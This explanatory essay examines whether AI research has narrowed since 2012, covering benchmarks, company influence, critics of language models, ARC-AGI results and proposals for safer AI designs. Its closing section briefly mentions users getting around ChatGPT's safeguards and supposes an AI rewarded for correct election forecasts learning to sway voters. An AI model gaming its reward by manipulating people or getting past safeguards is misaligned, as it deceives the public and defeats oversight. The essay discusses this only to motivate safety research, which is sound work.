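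L(t) = n₀ + K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The number of ideas starts near n₀, grows fastest in year t₀ and levels off at n₀ + K, a ceiling that ecologists call the carrying capacity. The growth rate r determines how quickly the number rises to that ceiling. From a later year, t_d, the model multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), so the number shrinks at rate r_d. The fall below the ceiling was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer.

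This is weak evidence for a general law. The model has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly counts, so the curve could fit almost any pattern. The most recent years are even less certain, because the data end in December 2025 and a noun used in 2025 can't pass the two-year test until the papers of 2026 are available. Lu and colleagues consider the years since 2022 too few for a definite conclusion about language models.

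Counting nouns also misses some of the most important ideas. "Attention", the central mechanism of the transformer, would not count as new because it was an ordinary word in abstracts long before 2017. A count would also include new names for old methods.

By the same counts, AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science after each breakthrough. The rate of new ideas in other subjects fell below its level before 2012, so if ideas are running out, the problem seems worse outside AI.

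### How benchmarks concentrated the field

A benchmark is a shared test with a task, example data and a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning to take over. They interviewed 45 people in universities, companies and government, and searched for five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

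The American government, not companies, introduced this system. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to know what he was getting for the money. He proposed a competition in which programs would transcribe recordings that the programs' developers had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively, a clearer result than the schools of AI had reached in decades of argument.

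Benchmarks took time to make the field uniform. Through the 1990s and 2000s, several machine learning methods were about equally accurate, and each had its own advantages. For example, people could follow how a decision tree reached its answer, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Researchers also valued methods that needed little data, and papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores later replaced most of these graphs.

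After AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, winning depended more on data and computing power. Neural networks kept improving with more of both, while other methods could not use either as well. For researchers who needed a record score to publish, the safest approach was to make small changes to the best existing system. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013.

The number of papers published each year on the rival methods stayed about the same. Koch and Peterson argue that methods that don't grow in such a fast-growing field lose relevance, and they call the result a monoculture. The term is reasonable as a description of influence, but a method with a steady output of papers still has people who know how to use it. So up to 2018, the rival methods had lost their prominence but had not been closed off.

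### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues compared papers published after 2015 that had a company author with those that did not. The company papers were less diverse on every measure, even when the researchers repeatedly drew equal samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies wrote more about language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of graphics processors. They wrote less about health, law, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

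Klinger and colleagues then tested whether companies had narrower research programmes than other organisations. They compared 118 organisations that had each published at least 100 AI papers, adjusting for the number of papers and the year. Companies were narrower on two measures, balance and the Rao–Stirling index, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. When they added a constant for each organisation, the direction of the effect reversed. The OECD's essay about the study, *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, reports that companies remained narrower even with this adjustment, but the 2022 version of the results does not support that.

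The reversal isn't evidence that companies do broader research, either. Google was a company in all three years of the comparison, so a constant for Google includes any effect of being a company, and the adjusted figures can't measure that effect separately.

Like the companies, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had narrow research programmes for their size, while smaller universities, many of them outside the United States, tended to have more varied ones. Most estimates for individual organisations were statistically uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the leading universities and companies were working on similar things.

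The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and just under a fifth in early 2020, so their own papers can explain only part of any narrowing. Their influence on other researchers may matter more. According to the OECD essay, papers with company authors received more citations even after allowing for topic. Companies also maintain the most popular programming tools and employ many of the people that universities train.

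Companies dominate much more clearly where research is expensive. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By then, industry's models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, reflecting a large difference in computing power. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Stanford University's AI Index later attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry. Governments spend far less than companies. Koch and Peterson put the American government's spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion for Google, Microsoft and Meta.

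Studies of published papers cannot include the work these companies keep private, and the leading American laboratories have disclosed less about their methods since 2023. AI research is narrower than it appears from published papers if the private work is mostly about scaling, and more varied if the companies are trying unusual ideas.

### Three possible causes

Companies may have narrowed the field because they prefer research that leads to a product soon and uses their own data and computers. Economists have models of why competing firms crowd into one line of research. But researchers may also have converged because deep learning gave better results. The cost of computation may also have played a part. People who can't afford to train a large model may adapt one that a company has released, and methods that suit the available chips have an advantage, an effect known as the hardware lottery.

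Deep learning's results best explain its surge after 2012. A university team trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, so other groups could follow without a company's money or computers. But researchers judged results by benchmark scores, and if they had given more credit to methods that used little data, they might have adopted deep learning more slowly.

The causes of the change in 2017 are much harder to separate. The transformer arrived while companies were hiring more researchers and computing power was growing quickly, so all three explanations predict greater concentration at about that time. The transformer may not have started the change, because Google published the design in mid-2017 and most researchers adopted it only over the next few years. Lu and colleagues also smoothed their yearly figures over three years, so it is hard to tell exactly when the change began.

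Lu and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Google, tested whether companies caused the narrowing by looking at structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers in that field adopted cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules, in the 2010s, after universities and public laboratories had improved it. New ideas rose and then declined, much as they did in computer science. A second, smaller peak followed AlphaFold, which a company developed.

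This shows that a field can go through such a cycle without a company behind the breakthrough, though companies may still have influenced AI. The comparison covers only the numbers of new and living ideas, while the evidence on concentrated attention and on people changing fields comes from computer science alone.

Interviews give more direct evidence about companies. People at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that the influence of large companies had fixed the field on scaling. A senior Apple scientist said that adding data and computation guarantees improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, then at Google, said that "you can always squeeze some extra juice out of scale". These accounts support the explanation based on company incentives, but they also show why it is hard to separate from the others, since companies preferred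 scaling largely because it worked and they could afford it.

The greater variety at small universities is just as ambiguous. Their researchers may value independence, or they may lack the money or training to use the leading methods. A better test would be a public programme that gave universities computing time by lottery. If the winners took up unusual methods they couldn't afford before, cost had been holding them back. If they trained the same models as everyone else, they probably believed in those models or needed the benchmark scores.

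The most likely explanation, on present evidence, is that researchers first followed a method that worked, and company money and the cost of computation then made it harder to pursue other approaches. Only the first part of this explanation has much evidence beyond the timing.

### Is convergence a sign of a healthy science?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field normally share a paradigm, an accepted way of choosing problems and judging solutions. They make rapid progress because they don't have to keep arguing about the foundations. From this point of view, the narrowing of AI research is a sign of success. The history of AI gives this some support. Early AI research was diverse, but its rival schools couldn't agree on what counted as progress, and benchmarks helped to settle the disagreement.

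Researchers who worry about narrowing concede that some of it may be harmless. The OECD essay says that concentration may simply save people from wasting effort on dead ends. Klinger and colleagues add that some of the diversity they measured may reflect inertia among academics who haven't learned the newer methods.

Lu and colleagues answer that they are concerned with whether a field keeps enough variety to build its next approach. It can do so while pursuing its current best approach intensively, but only if its journals, conferences and employers leave room for other ideas. They want to protect a range of ideas because nobody can reliably predict the next breakthrough. The OECD essay makes a similar argument by comparison with investors, who avoid putting everything into one asset when they can't predict which will do well. Neural networks themselves are the obvious example, since a small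 minority of researchers kept working on them until the rest of the field needed them.

This is a good argument for continuing work on alternatives, but a rising Gini coefficient does not show that researchers are abandoning them, since a method can lose share in a growing field and still gain researchers. Finding out whether AI is losing the ideas that could lead to its next breakthrough would require counting the people still working on each alternative and checking whether they have the money and equipment to test it properly.

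## Were rival approaches shut out, or did they lose on merit?

Several well-known researchers believe the rush into language models delayed more capable AI. Others reply that the rival methods had a chance to compete and did worse. The answer may differ from one method to another.

### The charge against language models

François Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting the excitement over large language models, which had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that in 2015 and 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but they progressed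 faster because they explored more directions.

Chollet's technical objection was that a language model stores a huge number of patterns and small procedures and retrieves one that fits, but can't make a new one when none fits. His example was a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed with a shift of nine. He still thought LLMs were useful and expected further scaling to pay off commercially.

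The 5–10 year figure is hard to take literally as a measure of lost work. By Chollet's account, the field was still open four years before the interview, so it could have lost at most about four years' work by then. The rest must be delay he expected in the future, which later results can test.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye. His estimate assumes 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, and two million optic nerve fibres each carrying one byte a second, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Much of this visual data is repetitive, because a room looks nearly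 the same from one second to the next, so equal numbers of bytes don't mean equal amounts to learn. LeCun replies that a system needs such regularities to learn from.

Later results have weakened another of LeCun's arguments, that a model writing one word at a time must drift off course. If each word has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 500-word answer has less than a 1% chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. Newer models do correct their own mistakes, and in 2025 language models solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require long proofs.

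The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the neglect of systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols partly on prejudice. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he recalls campaigning for them for nearly a decade, "often to exceptional hostility".

These critics disagree on what the field should have done. Chollet favours searching for programs, LeCun wants networks that learn to predict the physical world, and Marcus wants explicit symbols. Without the language model boom, their approaches would have competed with one another for money, and at least some would probably have disappointed their backers.

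### The "bitter lesson"

The best-known argument that rival approaches lost on merit is Sutton (2019), *The Bitter Lesson*. Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. He argues that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers prefer to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes theirs.

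Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

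In these cases the winning approaches did not start with more support. Sutton describes "enormous initial efforts" on the human-knowledge approach to Go, and most chess researchers worked on that approach too. Its defeat is therefore good evidence about merit, at least for those tasks. The success of language models since about 2020 is weaker evidence, because they have had most of the funding. Sutton's history supports learning over handwritten rules much better than it supports language models over other kinds of learning.

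Sutton's argument doesn't rule out Chollet's proposal either. Sutton says the two methods that keep improving with computation are search and learning, and program search is a kind of search. But he warns researchers against building in simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. Chollet considers such ideas part of the basic knowledge that any young child has, and he designed ARC-AGI to require little other knowledge.

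In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton himself criticized language models for learning what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal, so they have no way to judge whether an answer was good, and they don't change when events contradict their predictions. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model. Sutton said it could in principle, but that in practice people "get locked into the human knowledge approach".

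Patel thinks that training on human text gives a model a useful starting point, since it must get some answers right before it can learn from rewards. In a later episode, quoted in a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared text to fossil fuel, which would run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Developers already train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the approach Patel describes works for at least some tasks. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while a system has to discover the consequences of acting in the physical world.

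### What would a fair comparison look like?

Better results from the approach with more money can't show that it is the better approach. Suppose the error rates of two methods fall as people put more effort into them, according to these formulas:

error of A = 50% × effort^(−0.1)

error of B = 80% × effort^(−0.2)

| Units of effort | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 50% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
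| Error of B | 80% | 50% | 32% | 20% |

Suppose approach A gets 1,000 units of resources and approach B gets 10. A makes half as many errors and looks far better, but B would make fewer errors than A if both had 1,000 units. A small trial that gave each of them 10 units would also favour A. But someone who measured both at 1, 10 and 100 units would see B catching up and might pay for a larger trial.

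A useful comparison would give each approach the same computation, data and skilled engineering at several sizes, and compare how fast they improve on a task that both attempt. Even this would not be completely equal, because thousands of people have already refined the dominant method and its tools. That is a serious problem for a historian asking whether the field chose well, but it matters less to a funder deciding what to do next, who has to take the existing tools as given.

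Few comparisons meet this standard. Without such a comparison, one can usually establish only whether an approach lacked the resources for a serious trial, had one and lost, or was absorbed into language model systems.

### World models

LeCun's preferred design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. In a video of a falling cup, the system should predict that the cup will reach the floor but need not predict the reflections on it. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, it converts the current view and a picture of the goal into summaries, predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, and chooses the one that should end nearest the goal. The robot makes the first movement, then replans from the new view. In laboratories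 new to the system, robot arms picked up an unfamiliar object and put it elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. DeepMind also developed Dreamer, which trains inside its own learned model of an environment. In work published in *Nature* in 2025, Dreamer learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without any human examples.

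World models did receive some support. Meta backed LeCun's laboratory for more than a decade, and DeepMind kept developing world models while it built language models. In March 2026, AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest about that much every 12 hours in 2026, but it is also roughly what Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the year before GPT-3. AMI has much less money than its competitors, but it can still afford to test its approach seriously.

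Nobody has beaten world models at their main task, acting in unfamiliar physical surroundings. The most direct test would compare them with robot-control systems built from a language model trained on images, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, using the same robots, recordings and computing budget. Funders would learn much more from that test than from comparing V-JEPA 2 with a chatbot.

### Symbolic AI and program search

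Handwritten symbolic AI has been tried for a long time. It was the basis of the expert systems of the 1980s, and the Cyc project has spent about four decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand, accumulating tens of millions of rules. It did not lead to anything like a general reasoner. This is strong evidence against relying on handwritten knowledge alone to reach general AI, though not against using symbols as part of a system.

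Program search tries combinations of simple operations until one produces the required results. It can learn a rule from two or three examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 125,000 programs of three steps and about 10¹⁷ of ten. Chollet's solution in 2024 was to have neural networks suggest the likely next step. If they could narrow each choice to three candidates, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain.

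Large companies have built systems of roughly this kind. In Google's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It relies more on its neural network than Chollet's sketch does, but the search outside the network is still essential.

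Results in mathematics also offer some evidence that language models can do without symbolic tools. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working mainly in formal languages that a computer could check. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary English. The two approaches were not equally funded, but the formal systems came from a very rich company that wanted them to succeed.

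In 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up a laboratory called Ndea to pursue program search guided by deep learning. It is small compared with the big developers. Program search is probably still underfunded as a separate approach, but some language model systems now use its main idea.

### ARC-AGI as a test

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers should not help because every puzzle has a different rule. If language models led away from general intelligence, other methods should have kept winning on this test.

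For several years, program search outperformed large language models on Chollet's ARC puzzles. The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles with brute-force program search. GPT-3 scored 0% that year and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet in Willison (2024). Jack Cole's small language model reached about 35% by training afresh on each test puzzle. Chollet told Patel that it would have scored 1–2% without this step.

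In the same interview, Chollet doubted that an LLM would score 80% within a year. Six months later, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. It had trained on some of the public puzzles, which makes the result less impressive. Chollet still recognised an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

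The second version, released in 2025, was harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best score was 24%. All the teams had to work within the same tight limit on computing, so the contest came closer than most to comparing approaches at equal effort. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes the winning entry as a model trained on artificial puzzles and again on each test puzzle, combined with parts of a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer. A paper on that kind of network won the top research award. The network in the paper had about 7 million parameters, about one 25,000th as many as GPT-3.

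The contest therefore rewarded unusual ideas when computation was scarce. Outside it, the largest models soon did better. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both the first and second versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games, but the best models at launch scored below 1%. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% that summer and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

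Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring. At launch, the score for a completed level depended on the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human's. A model that took ten times as many moves as the human got 1%, while one that took 1.26 times as many got 63%. A model with some ability could therefore score very low, and moderate gains in efficiency could raise its score sharply.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for different amounts of reasoning:

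| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning lowered the cost on either harness because Astra needed fewer moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the near-perfect score. A forum commenter, intenex, points out that ARC Prize expected a similar harness to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score too, from 7.8% to about 30%. The Standard figures are better for comparing models. The higher score also counts when judging whether a system built on a language model can handle an unfamiliar game, because keeping earlier reasoning is a general aid and not a solution to the games.

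The test doesn't establish how far the ability extends. Chollet warned in 2024 that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and similar training on games is hard to rule out. ARC Prize says that mastering its closed, predictable games does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Astra's method makes it harder to say who was right. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games with logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track their state and plan moves. Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product uses symbolic world models, but cautioned that nobody outside the company knows how the system works or how robust this ability is. If Astra learned to do this in training, Marcus was right that symbols are useful, and Sutton was right that researchers don't need to build them in. If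 OpenAI's engineers built in special symbolic machinery, Marcus has a stronger case.

### How Chollet's view has changed

Chollet still distinguishes stored skill from the ability to learn something new. He wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". He also argues that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

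His estimate of how quickly the field is moving has changed. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI (Pixel Magazine).

This is consistent with his old view that bigger stores of knowledge aren't enough, since o3 and Astra do much more than retrieve an answer. But it weakens his 2024 charge that language models were leading the field astray. He had told Patel that adding deliberate reasoning to a language model was "the very hard and unobvious part", and within six months OpenAI made a large advance on it, starting from a language model. His complaint about secrecy is less affected, because open publication might have produced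 the same advance sooner.

### Alternatives to the transformer

A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 words needs about half a million comparisons and one of 100,000 words needs about five billion. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it with each new word. This saves time and memory, but the summary can lose a detail, such as one telephone number in a long list.

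Researchers have made good comparisons here, with nearly equal effort put into each design. In 2024 a group at Nvidia trained transformers, Mamba models and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The pure Mamba models did worse than the transformers at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. The hybrid, which kept a few transformer layers, beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced three-quarters of a model's attention layers, which compare word pieces with one another, with an alternative that needs less computation, and trained a conventional version in the same way. The modified model did better overall, needed up to 75% less memory for long texts, and generated text up to six times faster when the text was a million word pieces long.

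State-space models have been tested fairly. The pure form fell short on some important tests, and developers combined its best features with transformers in hybrid models. They could do this because a hybrid can use most of the same chips, data and training methods as a transformer, and because a company can change a model's internal design without changing its product.

Diffusion language models have been tested less. They start with a passage of blanks and fill in many words at once over several rounds. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model released in China in early 2025, roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on many tests after training on less than a sixth as much text. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote almost 1,500 word pieces a second. It was about as good as a small ordinary Gemini model at programming but worse at science questions. Inception, a start-up that sells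 diffusion models, raised $50 million in November 2025. That is enough to pay for small models but not for a test at the largest scale, so it is too early to say that diffusion has lost. Google could pay for such a test, and its decision on whether to run one would be informative if it published its reasons.

### Brain-like hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that do the calculations. In many of them, artificial neurons send a brief signal, or spike, only when something changes, which saves energy when little is happening. Intel's Hala Point system, introduced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts, about as much as a powerful electric heater.

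In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. GPT-3 was over 400 times larger, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the advantage would hold at the size of a modern model.

Of the four families, neuromorphic computing comes closest to having been shut out by a lack of commercial investment. The European Union and DARPA have funded research on it for many years, but no company has built and repeatedly improved neuromorphic chips for a mass market. The approach also has a technical problem, because its spikes are all or nothing, which doesn't suit backpropagation, so researchers have to use an approximation. Ordinary chips have also kept improving, which makes any new design harder to sell.

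Unconventional AI, founded by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency. If Hooker's estimate of the cost of developing a new chip is right, the company could afford several attempts.

### Money for other directions

Investors have recently given large sums to laboratories that promise something other than a bigger language model:

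| Laboratory | Programme | Approximate money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed research towards superintelligence | $3 billion |
| World Labs | Models of three-dimensional space | $1.2 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience without human data | $1 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract summaries | $1 billion |
| Unconventional AI | Energy-efficient, brain-inspired computers | $0.5 billion |

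Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, co-founded World Labs. Ineffable Intelligence is David Silver's company. He led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo and shares Sutton's emphasis on learning from experience. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to classify because it has revealed so little. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

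Together these laboratories have raised less than 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because much of the big companies' money goes on serving existing customers. The laboratories have raised enough to make it implausible that world models and learning from experience are shut out, since experienced researchers in these areas can hire staff and rent the same chips as everyone else.

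The new money doesn't show that these directions were well supported earlier. It went mainly to founders who were already famous, and it may partly reflect excitement over language models, which showed investors that an AI laboratory could become extremely valuable. A less prominent researcher with an equally good idea might still struggle to raise even $10 million. The newly funded companies also have few products to sell, so if confidence in AI falls, they may run out of money before they have tested their methods properly.

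## Did the commercial path close off safer designs?

Most of the newly funded laboratories promise more capable AI. Other researchers have proposed designs whose main attraction is that people could control them more easily. A safe design that works may still come too late if everyone already depends on a dangerous one.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they can influence how fast different technologies advance and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines and delaying biological weapons.

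Suppose a dangerous technology arrives six years before the defence against it, and each unprotected year carries a 2% risk of disaster. The total risk is about 11%. Bringing the defence forward or delaying the dangerous technology by three years cuts the risk to about 6%, even though both technologies still arrive.

The idea has an old precedent in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical, as Sandberg recalls in *Differential Technology Development*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted it for research funders and regulators in a 2022 paper, also called *Differential technology development*, and published a later version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They recommend favouring safety technologies, which make a risky technology less risky; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do; and substitutes, which provide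 similar benefits with less danger. They take low-emission energy as their model. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

AI is hard to classify because it could be either a danger or a protection against other dangers. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help manage other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Three proposals are based on the view that the main danger of powerful AI comes from agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to achieve goals. The proposals are meant to avoid that danger while keeping the benefits.

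### Many narrow services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could exceed human ability at nearly every task without any single system that pursues goals of its own. He imagined a large collection of services, each of which would do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stop. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and another look for faults, while engineers chose between the results. Other services would help people develop new ones, so the collection could improve quickly.

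AI systems have turned out less narrow than Drexler pictured. Companies now train one general model and sell it for translation, programming and many other tasks, because skills learned on one task help with others and one training run serves every customer. But a general model that answers a question and stops is still close to what Drexler meant by a service. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists similar ways to limit an AI system, such as restricting what it knows, which actions it can take or how far ahead it can plan. A company could apply most of these limits to its present models without new research, so this design is still available. But companies have little reason to offer only this kind of service when customers will pay for models that carry out longer tasks.

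### Mathematical guarantees

Testing can reveal faults in an AI system but can't show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of testing. It also discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without failing. This is only weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car with exactly that failure rate would do the same about 37% of the time. Relying on the car's record also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

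Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that a system is safe, or at least prove an upper limit on the chance of harm. This requires a world model, which here means a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

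A controller for a water tank is a simple example. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 cm. In the world model, the level rises by at most 3 cm a minute and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. If the controller starts closing the valve at 90 cm, the water can reach 96 cm at most, which proves that the controller meets the specification under this model. But if the level can really rise by 6 cm a minute, the water may reach 102 cm and exceed the limit, even though the proof contains no error, because the world model was wrong.

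A world model and a specification are far harder to write for a general assistant, whose surroundings include people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is difficult to define formally. Their approach is therefore much closer to practical use for power grids and security software than for chatbots.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is supporting work on mathematical guarantees for AI with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" systems that others can verify.

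Commercial AI then advanced faster than ARIA had expected. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme stopped choosing teams to develop specialised machine learning because he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to come from frontier models "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. The programme ends in 2027.

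The commercial path has probably made this research easier. A language model can search for a proof, and a small trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the model. But the same progress has made it harder to use the results as planned. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also says that its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available has proved false. If anyone can get a powerful model without a gatekeeper, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one. The research direction is still open, but the chance to put gatekeepers in place before powerful models spread is mostly gone.

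### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, wants to build AI that understands the world without trying to change it. He and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Scientists could use the system to form hypotheses and plan experiments. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

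The system should consider several theories at once. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory that is 90% likely to be right, and a 30% chance under another that is 10% likely to be right. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though it is almost harmless under the more likely theory.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal argument for the design's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main precautions. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system can learn why people write what they do without adopting their goals. Second, training never rewards the system for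 the consequences of its answers.

If developers rewarded an AI system whenever its published election forecast came true, it could learn to publish forecasts that influence voters. Scientist AI instead learns by explaining data, and users can ask it what would happen if its forecast had no effect on voters.

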